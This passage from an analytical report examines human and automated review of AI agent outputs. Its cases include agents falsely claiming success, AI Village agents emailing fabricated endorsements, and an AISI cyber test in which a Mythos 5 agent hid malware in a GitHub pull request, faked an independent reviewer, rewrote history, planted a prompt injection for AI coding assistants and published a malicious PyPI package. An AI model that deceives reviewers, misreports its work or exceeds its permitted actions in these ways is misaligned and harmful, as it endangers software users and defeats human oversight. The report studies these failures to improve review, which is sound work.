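A program can sometimes check the result directly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani analysed 9,876 runs of simulated customer service with models from eight families. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success although the system's records showed that the action had never happened. In the telecom tasks, where the customer could also operate the system, the share was only 3%. LLM judges systematically missed these false claims, but a program can detect them by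 looking up the booking, without having to judge the text. A similar check could have caught Wu's false review, because the failed model call could be recorded. The platform crisis had no such record, only the contaminated notes.

### An audit after the incidents

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks that existed before each one could have caught it. The checks could not have fully caught any of them, but could have given a partial warning for two (13%). Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure at least halfway for 13 of the 15 (87%).

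Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The 0% result was close to inevitable, though, because the audit covered only incidents, and a fault that a check catches in time doesn't become an incident. The 87% is Wu's own assessment of checks that Wu wrote with exactly these failures in mind, and it doesn't mean that the checks stopped 87% of actual repeats.

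In 12 of the 15 missed failures (80%), no check covered what went wrong. Checking more carefully against the existing rules would not have helped in those cases, but a person reading the output can notice that something is odd without a rule.

There is also some evidence from real repeats. Two days after Wu added a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool left out the same line in eight others. Wu now turns such lessons into general rules and then, where possible, into scanners that search the entire code for violations. By the end of the study there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure had recurred once a scanner covered it. That is encouraging, but some scanners had been running for only a few weeks. The published version of the software, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, includes a scanner for log messages that leak into results, which caused the platform crisis.

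### The defences

Wu guards against fabrications mainly by controlling what reaches the model. Error messages must use their separate channel, and a scanner enforces this throughout the code. The assistant removes technical alerts from the chat history before the model reads it, and agents can no longer write to files with a special meaning. These measures don't require anyone to decide whether a text is true. They would have stopped the platform crisis at the handoff, where the error was still recognisable as one.

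Wu added labels to handle material that is true but easy to misunderstand, such as the list of papers behind the fabricated release. Every source now reaches the model with a credibility rating on a five-step scale, and the model must label each connection it draws between fields as strong or weak. Wu also instructed the model not to invent facts and included a list of forbidden phrases from earlier fabrications.

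In the affected job, the kinds of wording Wu had targeted, such as long causal chains and claims of necessity, fell by 53% to 92%. The number of labelled claims rose from zero to about nine a day. Both figures measure wording, and a model that avoids "therefore" can still be wrong. A "weak" label helps only if the reader gives the claim less weight. Wu treats the instructions as the last line of defence and doesn't claim that they are enough.

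Breaking the system on purpose may be the most transferable of the defences. Whenever Wu adds a check, someone has to introduce the fault it is meant to detect, see whether the check catches it, and then undo the change. One such fault went undetected, and the search for the reason uncovered 67 checks, about 8% of the final 827, that had been running an empty piece of code and reporting success.

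Wu also ran 16 attacks on the whole system, ten of them replays of known incidents. An earlier round had exposed blind spots, and Wu added checks for them before the system reached its final score of 16 out of 16. That score confirms that the repairs worked, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle failures nobody has thought of.

Adding defences also added ways for the system to fail. A tool that Wu built to keep the schedule in line with the settings caused three incidents before Wu restricted it. A daily AI reviewer found real problems in the previous day's messages, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs and once reported that a complete text was cut off. Wu also kept the human reading, in a weekly half-hour session with no programming. The session covers needless alerts, delays, density of information and quality of responses, but has no separate item for whether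 statements are true. According to Wu, the human reading continued to find more than the automated checks did.

### Detection by the recipient

Wu was in a better position than most reviewers, with access to the notes, logs and code and the authority to change any of them. Wu also knew whether the project had been released, which an outside reader of the digest could not have known as easily. But Wu reviewed the messages only after they had arrived. When a personal assistant sends a false report, its owner loses some time and may make a wrong decision. If the same digest went to a mailing list, its readers would receive the false report before anyone had checked it.

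None of the paper's five groups of defences requires a person to approve a message before it goes out. Such a review would have given Wu a chance to stop the platform crisis. It would have missed other failures that the recipient could see. When all notifications went to a placeholder number for three days, for example, a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with their text.

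## Emails sent by AI agents without prior human review

Wu's assistant sent its false reports to its owner, but agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, sent theirs to charities and journalists outside the project. The Village has run every weekday since April 2025. Its agents, based on models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals such as organising an event or raising money. Each has its own computer. Binksmith, one of the project's creators, explains in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) that each also has a Google account with working email.

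About every 40 actions, an agent in the Village writes down what to remember, and a new session starts with those notes and recent chat messages in the prompt. When the notes get too long, the agent condenses them. A false claim can therefore spread to other agents through the chat, and to the same agent's later sessions through the notes.

Sage's staff set the agents' goals, usually a new one each week, and rarely step in after that. Viewers could also write in the chat until August 2025, when Sage closed it to them to see what the agents would do by themselves.

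### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025, Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing charities about it. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025), Sage's own account, describes what happened next.

Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, answered. It declined twice, in replies from different representatives to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Tekofsky, the reply to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. (An AI-written summary on AI Digest, Sage's website, says that no charity replied at all.)

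Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal as evidence that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for using other people's approval to win trust. That message still mentioned the refusal, but later emails left it out. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future outreach.

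The agents then expanded the claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It also told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3, an agent based on an OpenAI model, had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that the charity had validated it and was "deploying globally". One of the emails Kozobarich quotes claimed that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90%.

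Opus 4.1 had received a refusal of its own and understood it correctly. Its memory held both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, with nothing to reconcile them, and both were in every prompt it received. Kozobarich explains that repeated summarising can remove the doubts from a memory and leave only the conclusion. That probably happens often in the Village, but it can't fully explain this case, because the refusal survived the summarising.

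Tekofsky calls it doublethink and found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning. This does not settle why Opus 4.1 wrote what it did. For designing a review, it matters more that the agent had the correct information available and still wrote the false email. Even when a source is stored in an agent's memory, the text still needs to be checked against it.

### About 300 attempted emails

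On 3 November the agents got a new goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game, and began emailing games journalists and podcast hosts. This time they had no mistaken message from a colleague to build on, but most of the Claude agents still began making false claims after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game nationwide. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers, and wrote in its recorded reasoning only that such figures would demonstrate relevance. Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the outset, telling the host of one channel that it had followed the channel "for years".

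Distortion between agents is therefore only part of the explanation. Checking the Heifer claim when one agent passed it to another would have stopped that false statement from spreading, but each agent could also produce new ones while writing promotional text.

The four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks across both campaigns, and most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky doesn't say how many of the delivered emails contained false statements.

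GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. This is weak evidence about Gemini, because several of the Claude agents were also still accurate at the start of the puzzle campaign.

### What a release reviewer would have seen

The table compares what a reviewer could have concluded from the email alone and with Heifer's two replies attached, if Sage had held every email for approval.

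| Claim in the email | With the email alone | With Heifer's replies attached |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer validated the tool and is deploying it globally | Surprising for a new tool, but impossible to refute from the text | False, because Heifer declined |
| Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | Plausible | Unsupported, because Heifer mentioned no test |
| Heifer praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes | Odd for an anti-poverty charity | Unsupported |
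| One or two other charities are joining | Plausible | Still open, so the reviewer has to ask for their messages |

Even without any attachment, an attentive reviewer might have stopped the first email, because large charities don't adopt a stranger's software worldwide within days. But recognizing this takes some knowledge of charities, and the milder versions of the claim would have raised less suspicion. They read as normal messages, like the fail-plausible digests that Wu's assistant sent. With the replies attached, a reviewer could find the main falsehood in a few seconds.

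The attachment has to be the original document. If the agents had attached Sonnet 4.5's chat message as evidence, the reviewer would have found the word "validated" and might have considered the claim sourced. The reviewer also needs a rule for claims with no source document, such as the fictional testimonials. The simplest rule is to delete any factual claim for which the agent can't produce a source from outside the Village.

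Reading every email would have been tedious but feasible. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each email, 300 emails take ten hours. If the agents instead submit one template with five factual claims that each take ten minutes to trace to a source, approval takes less than an hour. These times are assumptions, but the template saves more time with each additional email. The reviewer can also make one decision carefully instead of rushing through 300.

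Approving a template saves people from reviewing every email only if the agents can't change it afterwards. A reviewer who read only the first few puzzle-game emails, which were mostly accurate, would have let through the fabrications that came later. A program can compare each outgoing email with the approved wording and hold back any that differ in more than the recipient's name. This also blocks personal touches, such as the claim to have followed a channel for years.

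Requiring each agent to name the page where it found an address would also have helped, because most of the 300 emails would have failed this check before anyone read them. Reading 40 emails with real addresses at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, not much longer than checking the template.

### Thank-you emails at Christmas

By December at least one agent had become better at finding real addresses. On 22 December Sage asked the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to a summary in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, mainly to programmers and educators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which comes with a warning about possible errors.

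On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from data on the agent project's public website. The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals its author's email. It followed a strict procedure for checking its work, which included confirming that Gmail displayed "Message sent" and that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The procedure did not include checking whether Pike would want the email.

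He did not, and said so in a furious and widely shared post. Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied with one word: "Stop." (The AI-written summary dates that reply to 18 minutes before Opus 4.5 emailed him, so either another agent had written to him earlier or the summary has the time wrong.)

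The email to Pike was broadly accurate, so a reviewer checking it against every source would have found little to correct. The reviewer could still have stopped it by asking whether a stranger wants praise from a machine on Christmas morning. The answer hardly depends on the email's wording, so Sage could have settled the question once, when it set the goal. That goal probably led the agents to contact strangers, because it rewarded them for collecting confirmations from many different people.

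### The dispute over sending without review

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks Tekofsky's post about the earlier emails missed the point. He argues that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the fault lay in letting them email people outside the experiment without human review. He thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Willison (2026) made the same argument in May about another experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders.

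Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not yet grappled with the question. He expected the emails to waste very little of anyone's time. But he conceded that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty campaign. He seems right about that, since Sage had published its own account a month before Christmas of about 300 attempted emails.

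The case for leaving the agents alone is that some behaviour appears only when they can act freely. Tekofsky's post *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* argues that standard tests can't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal. Binksmith adds that tasks such as running a shop or organising an event require contact with the real world. He also defended observing agents as they pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important", Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*. Some supporters want much more of this work. *My pitch for the AI Village* announces a $100,000 donation and suggests funding of about $4 million a year.

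Review would also have changed what Sage observed. If a reviewer had rejected the first email that mentioned Heifer's approval and explained why, the agents might never have gone on to claim 100 million beneficiaries. And the harm from a few dozen promotional emails was small.

The recipients had not agreed to even a small harm, though, and the benefits went to Sage and other researchers. Besides wasting time, the emails could have led another charity to spend money or staff time on the tool because it trusted Heifer's supposed judgement. Heifer could also have had to explain an endorsement it never gave.

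Sage could have learned most of what it learned without delivering the false emails. Tekofsky's findings come from the texts the agents wrote, most of which never reached a reader. Sage could have held each email and recorded it as an attempt, without telling the agents why. Holding every email would have lost the real replies, which matter because the Heifer story began with one. But a reviewer could have let an accurate first email through to Heifer and blocked the later false ones. On balance, Willison has the better argument, at least for messages to people who never agreed to take part.

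### The rule in force now

Sage first responded by instructing the agents, in their prompts, not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. It had done this by 26 December, and later that day it also prohibited comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. Willison initially thought Sage should disable the email accounts, then noticed that an agent with a web browser could open a new account elsewhere.

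The present rule requires agents to get human approval before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. An agent submits the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool, and Sage's staff approve or deny the request depending on whether the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that Sage introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. A later version of the FAQ, in the AI Village newsletter, contains the same rule.

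This is a release review, but it happens only if the agent asks for it. When Sage denies a request, the agent is instructed by a prompt not to go ahead, and the FAQ describes no technical barrier that would stop it. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects, suggests stricter rules, under which the agent writes the text and a person sends it. These rules are still instructions, and an agent that has the password to an email account can break them.

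Tighter rules may make agents less effective. Kozobarich found that the ban on contacting strangers made it harder for the agents to reach donors during a 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. They raised less than in 2025, but AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of human help in the chat and the fading novelty of an AI-run fundraiser.

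Agents may still reply without approval to people who contacted them first, so a journalist who writes in with a question could receive invented user numbers that no person has checked. For emails that do need approval, the criterion is based on the message's value to the recipient, not its truth, and the request contains only the recipient and the text. Unless Sage's reviewers also check the logs, they are in the position described in the table's middle column, and a benefits tool that Heifer had supposedly adopted would look quite valuable to another charity.

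## A malicious code change refused by a human maintainer

The agents behind the false emails in the AI Village had no recorded plan to deceive anyone. In July 2026, however, during a British government test, an agent planned to deceive people, including the person deciding whether to accept its code.

### Why merging code is an external release

On GitHub, a website where developers share code, anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. The pull request lists the lines to add or remove, and other users can comment on it. A maintainer, someone who looks after the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the program.

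Merging is an external release because other people run the result. Developers receive the code when they update their copies, and users receive it when they download the next version. In this case a merge would have compromised both groups, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer's decision was therefore a release review, but the reviewer was outside the organisation that ran the agent.

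### The test and the 19 actions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do before their public release. One method is the cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models on two such ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

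Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI warns that most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

Counting runs gives a better idea of how common the behaviour was than counting actions. It occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35, with both of Sol's actions coming from that single run. These rates still aren't a fair comparison of the models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI hasn't shown that it tested them under matching conditions.

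### From a bug fix to a refusal

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with AISI. It wrongly concluded that an automatic update would carry their software into the simulated network. It reasoned that if it could get malicious code into the software, it could take over a machine there.

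The agent chose myNetwork, a program that scans networks, and submitted a pull request that fixed a bug. The fix worked, but the pull request also contained hidden code that would install malware. A reviewer who tested only the fix would have found nothing wrong.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the hidden code and posted a warning, as he recounts in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story. The agent replied that its change was harmless. It then opened a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to claim that the engineer had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

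According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Willison (2026) reproduces the summary in *Incident Report*, a blog post with the same title as AISI's.

The agent also tried to hide the evidence. It replaced the malicious code, rewrote the version history, and described the code as left over from private testing. The replacement was also malicious, and there were three versions in all. Outside GitHub, the agent used false identities to send the two developers five file transfers. Two contained malicious code, and the other three contained arguments for the merge. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

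The maintainer eventually closed the request "for security reasons".

### Who caught it

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the order of events suggests that Demir caught it and the maintainer then agreed. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the maintainer confirmed that the request contained malware. It is unclear whether the maintainer had doubts before Demir's warning, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer for comment.

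Demir also found a bug report by the same agent on another project. It contained suspicious instructions, and he ran the script it pointed to inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer. (Gooding says he found the bug report before the pull request, while SC Media gives the opposite order.) When two accounts contradicted him with detailed explanations, he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. His own test of the code and an assessment by Anthropic's Claude chatbot convinced him that he had been right.

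The malicious agent also ran on a Claude model, so the chatbot might have shared some of its blind spots. But the chatbot could examine the code itself, while the LLM judges had no source to examine. One correct answer is little evidence of how often this would work.

Demir could read the public code and had time to do so, but only the maintainer had the authority to refuse the merge. The attempt failed because Demir and the maintainer were both reading the same page.

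Demir was there on his own initiative. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for projects to improve his CV. If he had got an internship, he might never have seen the pull request.

This supports AISI's judgement that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended more on human vigilance than on a reliable technical barrier. One technical measure did help. Because the account had never contributed before, GitHub held back the project's automated checks on the code until someone approved them, and nobody did. But a maintainer can lift that hold, so it also relies on a person paying attention.

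### How much the test conditions explain

AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Besides the open internet access and the missing filters, there was a mistake in the instructions. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt ruled out the intended way into the network, which made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the test.

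The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comments in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains the malicious code well but the German engineer less well, since AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, though it hadn't forbidden deception either.

AISI also doesn't know whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had earlier ruled out a different attack because it could do real harm. Shortly before it opened the pull request, it concluded that GitHub was probably real. AISI had only summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may leave out some of what it considered.

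Later experiments make a one-off misunderstanding a less likely explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

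Anthropic did its own analysis, which restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays and three other models in 0% to 13%, reports Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% can't be read as a rate for normal use, because every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack once. The gap between the models is harder to blame on the test, which was similar for all of them. (Järviniemi and colleagues did find similar problems in models from other companies.)

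AISI also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In August the two were still working out the review's scope, and no result appears to have been published by late October.

The maintainer did not have to settle any of this, because the code would have harmed the program's users regardless of what the agent believed about them.

### Two endorsements from one agent

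Anyone who counted opinions under the pull request would have found two accounts in favour and one against. The formula that Hossain and colleagues use for panels of judges shows what the two were worth. When one agent controls both accounts, their errors are perfectly correlated, so ρ is 1:

n_eff = 2 / (1 + (2 − 1) × 1) = 1

Ten such accounts would still count as one opinion. That opinion came from the change's own author, so the change had no independent reviews in its favour.

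A maintainer can't easily see this from the outside. Gooding notes that an agent could produce the signals maintainers usually rely on, such as a contributor's history and feedback from other users. Account names don't reliably identify agents either. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left the credentials for its GitHub account in a public place. Agents in three other runs, including one that used GPT-5.6 Sol, found them and used the account. The first agent left written instructions for the others instead of changing the credentials. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

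Reports differ on why the credentials were public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent sharing them so that others could use them, while The Hacker News says the agent's attack code needed them to communicate. Either way, several agents from two rival companies shared one account here, whereas in the first run a single agent had several accounts.

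Demir was also a stranger to the maintainer, and a dishonest user could invent a warning to block a good change. But both sides had made claims about what the code did, which the maintainer could check against the code without knowing who had made them. An endorsement is useful if it helps the reviewer find what to check, but it is close to worthless as a vote.

The reviewer also has to be sure which version an endorsement or warning refers to. After the agent replaced its code, someone following up Demir's warning could have found different code in the place he described and wrongly concluded that he was mistaken. As with the email templates in the AI Village, the remedy is to tie each warning or approval to one fixed version, which GitHub allows, and to treat every replacement as a new proposal.

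### Attacks on the reviewer

Checking the agent's code was riskier than closely reading the false Boeing report, which harms no one. When Demir ran the suspicious script, the agent briefly gained control inside his container and installed a program to look for GitHub credentials, but it never retrieved anything. Without the container, the same test could have exposed his own accounts. The files sent to the developers had a similar purpose, according to SC Media. With stolen credentials, the agent could have merged its change itself and avoided the review.

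The agent also wrote text aimed at other AI systems. The bug report that Demir found contained a prompt injection with instructions for AI coding assistants to download and run a script. The injection did not appear on the normal web page, but a program that fetched the report would receive it. In another message, the agent imitated an automated notice to tell the next AI agent that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

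That notice resembles the word "validated" in the Village agents' memory, except that its author knew nobody had approved the change. It would work best on an agent that accepts such a statement from an earlier agent without checking who approved the change. GitHub keeps its own record of approvals, which nobody can alter by writing a comment.

Hidden text is a particular problem for people who review with the help of AI. Some maintainers have an assistant sort incoming reports, understandably, given how much code awaits review. The assistant then reads instructions that the maintainer can't see, even by reading the page carefully. If the assistant follows those instructions, the maintainer may get a misleading summary and a compromised computer.

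### A release with no reviewer

Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a case in which malicious code went public without anyone having to approve it. Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The model found instructions telling the company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, expecting the company's computers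 to install it.

The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code copied the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security software removed the package automatically, but only after those 15 systems had run it.

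Early in the run, the model had rightly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Nothing in the set-up made the model pause or ask a person when it raised the objection. If it had been required to ask someone at Anthropic before publishing anything, that person would have learned at once that the test had internet access.

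The two incidents differ in when people could check the code. On GitHub, the code stayed unmerged while people argued about it, and a doubtful maintainer could leave it that way. On PyPI, the code was available immediately, so any check could only limit how many systems it reached. The incidents aren't a controlled comparison of review and no review. They involved different attacks and different numbers of potential victims, and another maintainer might have merged the change to myNetwork.

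The AISI test also had an unreviewed route, through which malicious code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's automated containers during the run with the shared account. AISI found no sign that the code escaped, so the containers' isolation provided the protection that a reviewer provided for myNetwork.

### Attempts after a refusal

Sending work back after a pipeline makes an unintentional error usually helps, or at least does no harm, but this agent used each objection to prepare its next attempt. According to AISI, it also considered returning under a new identity.

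That reverses an advantage that reviewers have with accidental errors. A reviewer of the Boeing report could block it by finding any one of two or three false figures. A malicious agent can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If s is the chance that one attempt gets past a reviewer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a reviewer catches 95% of malicious changes, s is 0.05. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is then 14% for three attempts and 64% for 20. The 95% is an assumption, and the formula treats the attempts as independent. A maintainer who has just caught an agent will be more careful the next time, so repeated attempts on one project probably succeed less often than calculated here. But attempts on 20 projects with 20 different maintainers who don't know of each other's cases are fairly close to independent.

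A refusal therefore protects more people if the maintainer also reports the account. GitHub suspended the false identities in this case, but only AISI could stop the agent from creating others. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. General monitoring raised the alert, independently of the pull request, after detecting traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

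Nobody at AISI watched the agents' actions as they happened or had to approve them, so a student and a volunteer project did the checking instead. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start.

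AISI now plans to have a second model review each action before the agent carries it out. It concedes that this is difficult in cyber tests, where permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. Restricting which websites an agent can reach is simpler, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. AISI had intended to build such restrictions since April, but prioritised making the tests harder.

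## Agent-run research and AI-assisted publications under expert and editorial review

Demir could find out whether the agent's code was malicious by running it. A research paper is harder to review, because it can report every experiment truthfully and still draw a conclusion that the experiments don't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts review two papers that AI agents had produced with very little human help, and the experts rejected both.

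### Two research papers written by agents

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have worked on the question for months. Both papers in the study were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

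A team with members at AISI wanted to know whether a language model's personality can be split into traits, such as formality or caution, and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A team that includes Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto wanted an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes in harmless ways.

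Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had rented processors for its experiments, $3,000 to spend on model use, and six days to work, including a one-day extension. It could pass tasks to subagents and build on their results, so each run was a small multi-agent pipeline. The researchers stepped in only to grant the extension, work around a software bug, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. The personality paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper received a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

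Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tested a handful of signals from inside TabPFN, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no internal signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper then recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions, which Nguyen recognised as other researchers' work. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix gave different rules for triggering it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes.

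David Africa of AISI objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and that its measurements of them were potentially circular. For example, the agent trained a model on cheerful text and then counted cheerful words in the model's output. That count could rise even if the model had learned only the vocabulary. He also found the writing so dense and hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

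Neither paper failed because of invented results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a subagent had made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft. These handoff checks seem to have worked better than the ones in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, though five cases are very few and the logs may contain others that nobody noticed. The errors left for the experts were mostly ones of judgement.

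### What the automated reviewers had already flagged

AI reviewers pointed out most of the faults that experts later found in the papers. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing subagent that received only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form. The table compares the subagents' final reviews with the experts'.

| Paper | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
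| Personality | The traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personality | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personality | Dense, hedged writing hides what the agent did | One hedged passage of 40 lines argues with imaginary reviewers |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six failed signals don't prove that there is no advantage |
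| TabPFN | The recommended alarm copies earlier work | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people already believed |

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It did much better than the reviewing agent in the Boeing example, which also had only the draft and approved it, probably because the errors were of different kinds. A reviewer can spot a conclusion that goes too far from the draft alone, because the draft also describes the experiments, but needs the filing to spot a wrong cost figure.

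The objections did little good, because the agents answered them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent looked for a better idea, although both had time and more than half of their model budget left. The AI reviewers made this easier because they listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones and mostly recommended "weak reject" where the experts gave harsher ratings. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so a conference would have rejected them unread. The agents knew the limit, and a program that counts pages could have enforced it.

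Letting the AI reviewer decide would be premature. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

The experts' reviews took far more time than most organisations can give. Kirgis and colleagues write that this kind of grading takes days, though they don't say how many hours, and they cite the time needed as a reason for studying only two papers. Separately from the grading, their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

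The graders may have been too harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they are co-authors of the study. Its core team also openly doubts that AI will soon achieve runaway self-improvement. But most of the faults are specific enough for someone else to check, and the AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend. When the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems recurred, although that agent found real data.

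Papers written by agents can pass review. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes running a pipeline of six agents on four research projects. Three failed partway through. The fourth produced a paper that human and AI reviewers accepted for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

One acceptance is weak evidence of quality, even at an established conference. NeurIPS has twice given some of its submissions to two separate committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

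### A consulting report that cited the wrong evidence

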